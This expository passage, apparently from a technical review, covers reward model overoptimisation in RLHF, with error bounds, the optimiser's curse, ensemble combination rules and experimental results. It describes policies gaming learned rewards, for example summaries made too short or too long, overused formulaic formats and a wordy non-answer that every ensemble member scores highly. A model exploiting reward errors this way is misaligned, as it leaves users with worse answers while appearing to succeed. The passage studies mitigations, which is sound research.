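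Afrin and Shihab bound this cost without assuming anything about how quality is distributed. If the tails of the ensemble's error are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[q_{\text{best}} - q_{\text{selected}}\big] \;\le\; 2\sqrt{2 v \log K}$$

The selected response has the highest score, so its quality plus its error is at least the quality plus error of the best response. The quality lost is therefore at most the gap between the largest and smallest of the K errors. To bound the largest error, take any t > 0. Then

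$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[\max_k e_k]} \le \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k e^{t e_k}\Big] \le K e^{t^2 v/2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\max_k e_k\big] \le \frac{\log K}{t} + \frac{t v}{2}$$

Choosing t = √(2 log K / v) makes the right-hand side √(2v log K). The same argument applies to the smallest error, which gives the factor of two.

In the example, the bound is 4.71 for one model and 3.65 for the ensemble, about ten times the actual costs of 0.52 and 0.37. It was similarly loose in Afrin and Shihab's simulations, where the cost never exceeded 12% of the bound. The formula is more useful for showing how the risk grows with the number of candidates. Going from 16 to 256 raises the bound by only 41%. But the formula doesn't cover training a language model against the ensemble, because the language model can learn to produce responses on which the ensemble's errors are unusually large.

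Gao and his co-authors point out that with normally distributed errors like these, a longer search never lowers true quality on average. They conclude that the falls they observed must have another cause. One possibility is rare, large errors. Suppose a reward model scores ordinary responses perfectly, but one response in 1,000 contains a trick that earns it a score of 5 when its true quality is −5. The highest-scoring of 50 responses has an average score of 2.4 and an average quality of 1.9, which is close to the peak quality. With 1,000 responses, the average score rises to 4.4 and the average quality falls to −2.0.

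### The optimiser's curse

Even if every estimate is unbiased, the highest one is likely to be too high, because choosing the highest favours upward errors. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006, and recommended correcting for it with Bayes' rule. Let m_k be the posterior mean quality of response k given the data D, and let k* be the response with the highest m_k. Since D determines k*,

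$$\mathbb{E}\big[q_{k^*} - m_{k^*}\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[q_{k^*} \mid D\big] - m_{k^*}\Big] = 0$$

So when a learner maximises the mean of a correct posterior, the true reward is, on average, no lower than its estimate. Considering more candidates can't lower its expected true reward, because the highest of the m_k can't decrease.

Overoptimisation therefore shows that the learned reward was not the mean of a correct posterior. A single fall in true reward could be bad luck, since the result holds only on average over the reward functions in the posterior. But researchers have seen falls with many reward models and several stand-ins for the true reward.

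Correcting the estimates doesn't always change the choice. In the example with normal errors, the posterior mean is the score divided by 1 + v, so the correction removes the disappointment but keeps the ranking the same. The ranking can change when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose quality has mean 0 and variance 1, response A scores 3 with an error variance of 4, and response B scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25. The posterior means are 0.6 for A and 1.6 for B, so B ranks higher despite its lower score. In the example with the trick, a learner that modelled the trick would attribute a score of exactly 5 to it and expect a quality of −5. In both cases the learner looks cautious only because it is maximising expected reward.

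### Combining the members

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to turn several scores into one: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance between members. Hahami and colleagues later showed that all three are special or limiting cases of their cautious formula:

$$\tilde r = -\tau \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big]$$

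The expectation is over the posterior or the members of the ensemble. The formula approaches the mean as τ grows and the minimum as τ approaches zero. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula equals μ − σ²/(2τ), which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2τ).

The table applies these rules to the trick response, with τ = 1 and an ensemble of five. Members that make the error score it 5, and the others correctly score it −5. Suppose all five members score the best ordinary response 2.2, so its combined score is 2.2 under every rule. The ensemble then selects the trick whenever the trick's combined score is above 2.2.

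| Rule | One member makes the error | Four make it | All five make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −3 | 3 | 5 |
| Minimum | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| Mean minus half the variance | −11 | −5 | 5 |
| Cautious formula | −4.8 | −3.4 | 5 |
| Optimistic formula | 3.4 | 4.8 | 5 |

Averaging is enough when one member makes the error. When four do, only the cautious rules reject the trick, and when all five do, no rule can. The variance rule can also give a response a lower score than any member did, as the −11 shows. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw but still recommend the rule for small ensembles, which don't contain enough information to estimate the rest of the distribution. Even the variance is hard to estimate from five members, with a typical error of about 71%.

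The optimistic formula in the last row, τ log E[e^{r/τ}], is the counterpart of the cautious one. The exponential curves upwards, so one very high score adds more to the average than one very low score takes away, and a single mistaken member is enough to get the trick selected. Neither formula maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty, as the mean does. When four of the five members make the error, the adversary that the cautious formula guards against raises the weight of the one member that doesn't from 0.2 to almost 1.

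Hahami and colleagues suggest setting τ to the weight of the KL penalty so that developers don't have to choose λ separately, though they acknowledge that τ and the KL weight needn't be equal. Coste and colleagues often used a KL weight of 0.01, which would make λ 50. They got their best results in best-of-K tests with λ = 0.5, so the proposed default is far more cautious than any value that worked in those tests.

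### Early experiments

Measuring overoptimisation requires a true reward to compare with the learned one. Asking people to judge every response would cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller "proxy" models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the proxies and recorded the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

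$$R_{\text{best-of-}K} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-K selection, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. The researchers chose this curve using searches of up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores.

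*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) extended this work with a law that includes the amount of preference data. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Leaving out the reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied language models trained directly on preferences and found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits their win rates, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for response length didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

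Coste and colleagues repeated Gao's experiment with ensembles of five. Their gold standard was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences, and most of their proxies had 44 million parameters. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. When the language model wrote 12,500 responses per prompt, the most they tested, all three combination rules improved the gold score by up to about 30% over the average single model with clean labels, and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

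Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough, without noticeably reducing performance. With noisy labels, the variance between ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold during training on the mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. This suggests that a policy trained on the mean moves towards responses that some members score too highly. Four members worked noticeably better than three, and adding a fifth usually helped little.

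This setup favours ensembles because it included random label noise but no consistent human bias. The members differed only in the random initialisation of their final layer and the order of their data, so they all saw the same flipped labels. But random flips contain no pattern that a model could apply to new responses. If the labels had come from a real annotator who preferred long answers, every member would have learned that preference.

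In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. On familiar data, the 25 were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on two of the tasks. Models with the same pretraining were more likely to overestimate the same responses.

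Ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining did better than ensembles of five with the same pretraining, and both did better than single models. Taking the minimum of the members' scores worked less well than taking the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation. However, no ensemble eliminated reward hacking. Models trained to write factual summaries made them too short, models trained on people's judgements of summary quality made them too long, and assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats. In one example, every member of the ensemble gave a positive score to a wordy reply that didn't answer the question.

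Running five large reward models takes a lot of compute. In 2024 Alexandre Ramé and colleagues proposed averaging the weights of several fine-tuned reward models to produce one model, which takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. Hahami and colleagues note that this gains robustness but loses the information about uncertainty. The averaged model produces only one score, so there is no disagreement to penalise, and weight averaging can offer some of the benefits of the mean but not those of the cautious rules.

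### Newer methods

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) multiply the KL penalty by the variance between reward models, so the penalty is larger for moving towards responses whose scores are uncertain. They trained ten reward models, and trained GPT-2, a small language model, 80 times with the ordinary penalty and 80 times with the new one. A larger reward model served as the true reward. The average true reward was statistically the same, at 0.31 and 0.34, but the share of runs that ended up worse than the initial policy fell from 29% to 5%, because the results varied much less from run to run.

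Banerjee and colleagues didn't compare their method with a stronger penalty applied everywhere, which would also have made the results less variable. But a stronger penalty should have pulled the average back towards the initial policy, and with their method the average didn't fall. They ran six further tests in which a language model gave each response a range of scores instead of a single one. The risk fell in all six, from 36% to 7% in one but only from 48% to 41% in another. However, the true reward in these tests was the middle of the range, so the policy had no shared error to exploit.

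Uncertain scores can be especially harmful in a popular kind of reinforcement learning that compares each response with others to the same prompt. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, in which a user asks for a brief tip. A concise, useful answer scores 8, but a long, repetitive one scores 20 and raises the group's average to 9. Training then discourages the useful answer and strongly encourages the bad one. They propose predicting a range for each reward and giving less weight to responses with wide ranges. When each method was tested on the half of one dataset's test data where it was most certain, their reward predictions explained 54% of the variation, compared with 40% for an ensemble. They claim in the abstract that their method reduces reward hacking, but their experiments don't include any policy training.

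*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) makes reward estimates cautious without an ensemble. It trains a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network predicts poorly on unusual responses, so its error is subtracted from the reward. The table shows the percentage of problems a 3-billion-parameter language model solved, first with the best number of candidate responses and then with 512.

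| Test | Reward model alone | Typicality alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BBH-Hard (general reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

The penalty prevents most of the decline on GSM8K, where the small network was trained. But choosing the most typical response, without using the reward model, does almost as well there and better on the other two tests. The reward model therefore added little in these tests, and on BBH-Hard it made results worse. Some of the penalty's benefit may also come from rejecting responses in the wrong format. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the response the reward model scored highest was wrong and also ignored the required answer format, which can make a response unusual. Penalising unusual responses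 could also reject exceptionally good ones.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model meant to prevent the errors that ensemble members share, instead of detecting disagreement between members. Its reward is a sum of non-negative factors, with a prior that pushes most of them towards zero. Trained on 40,000 comparisons, the model predicted 74.2% of held-out preferences, compared with 69.9% for an ensemble and 68.8% for an ordinary reward model. On a test in which the worse answers are deliberately longer, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.49 to 0.12. If every member of an ensemble would learn to reward length, averaging them couldn't achieve this reduction.

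The evidence from policy training is weaker. Duan and colleagues report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 percentage points for two language models on eight benchmarks. But averaging their results for the individual benchmarks gives gains of only 7.5 and 0.2 points, and two benchmarks account for almost all of the larger gain. For the second model, four of the five rival methods had higher averages. However, two human experts who judged 50 pairs of answers preferred the trained version of the first model to the original, by 51% to 31%.

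### Averaging, caution or less optimisation?

In best-of-K selection, most of an ensemble's gain seems to come from averaging. All three rules that Coste and colleagues tried improved the gold score by similar amounts, and caution helped mainly at the end of very long searches with noisy labels. Afrin and Shihab found the same in an audit of five reward models on mathematics problems with 32 candidate answers each. On average, the ensemble raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points over a single model. On the 120 test problems, the plain mean selected 12 correct answers, while the two cautious rules, the minimum and the variance penalty, each selected 13. This difference is too small to favour the cautious rules, although the language model was so weak that it rarely produced a correct answer.

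The case for caution is stronger in reinforcement learning, where the policy can keep moving towards whichever responses the members overrate. In Coste's experiments, the cautious rules did better than the mean when there was no KL penalty. An ensemble's advantage over a single model also depends on when the optimisation stops. The gains of 30% and 75% compare results after 12,500 responses, by which time performance with a single model may be well past its peak. The gains would be smaller if optimisation against the single model had stopped at the right moment.

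Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, give a theoretical argument for limiting optimisation. Earlier work, which measured expected reward and assumed a small squared error in the learned reward, had proved that best-of-K selection can be worse than a more complicated method that penalises unlikely responses. Sriraman and Block measure how often the selected response beats one from the initial policy, and assume that the reward model ranks most pairs correctly. Under those conditions, best-of-K selection with a well-chosen K is optimal. Too large a K still leads to reward hacking, so they also propose a variant whose guarantee doesn't get worse as K grows.

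Their result is less reassuring if we care about expected reward. A win rate counts a slightly worse response the same as a disastrous one, and Sriraman and Block show that ranking most pairs correctly doesn't guarantee a small loss in expected reward. An assistant could have a high win rate and still occasionally delete someone's important files.

A stronger KL penalty can prevent overoptimisation by itself, but it can also limit how much the policy improves. In the noisy setting, Coste and colleagues needed a weight of 0.2, 20 times the weight that was enough with a cautious ensemble, and the final gold score was significantly lower. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. It didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy, although they warn that this may depend on their training settings. The example with the trick shows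 the same trade-off. Stopping at 50 responses gives an average quality of 1.9. If only one of the five members makes the error, averaging the members' scores rules out the trick, and a search through 1,000 responses reaches 3.2.

If all five members make the error, stopping early is the only one of these defences that still works, because it doesn't depend on the members disagreeing. But the ensemble's scores keep rising as the true quality falls, so developers have to judge some of the responses in another way to find out when to stop.
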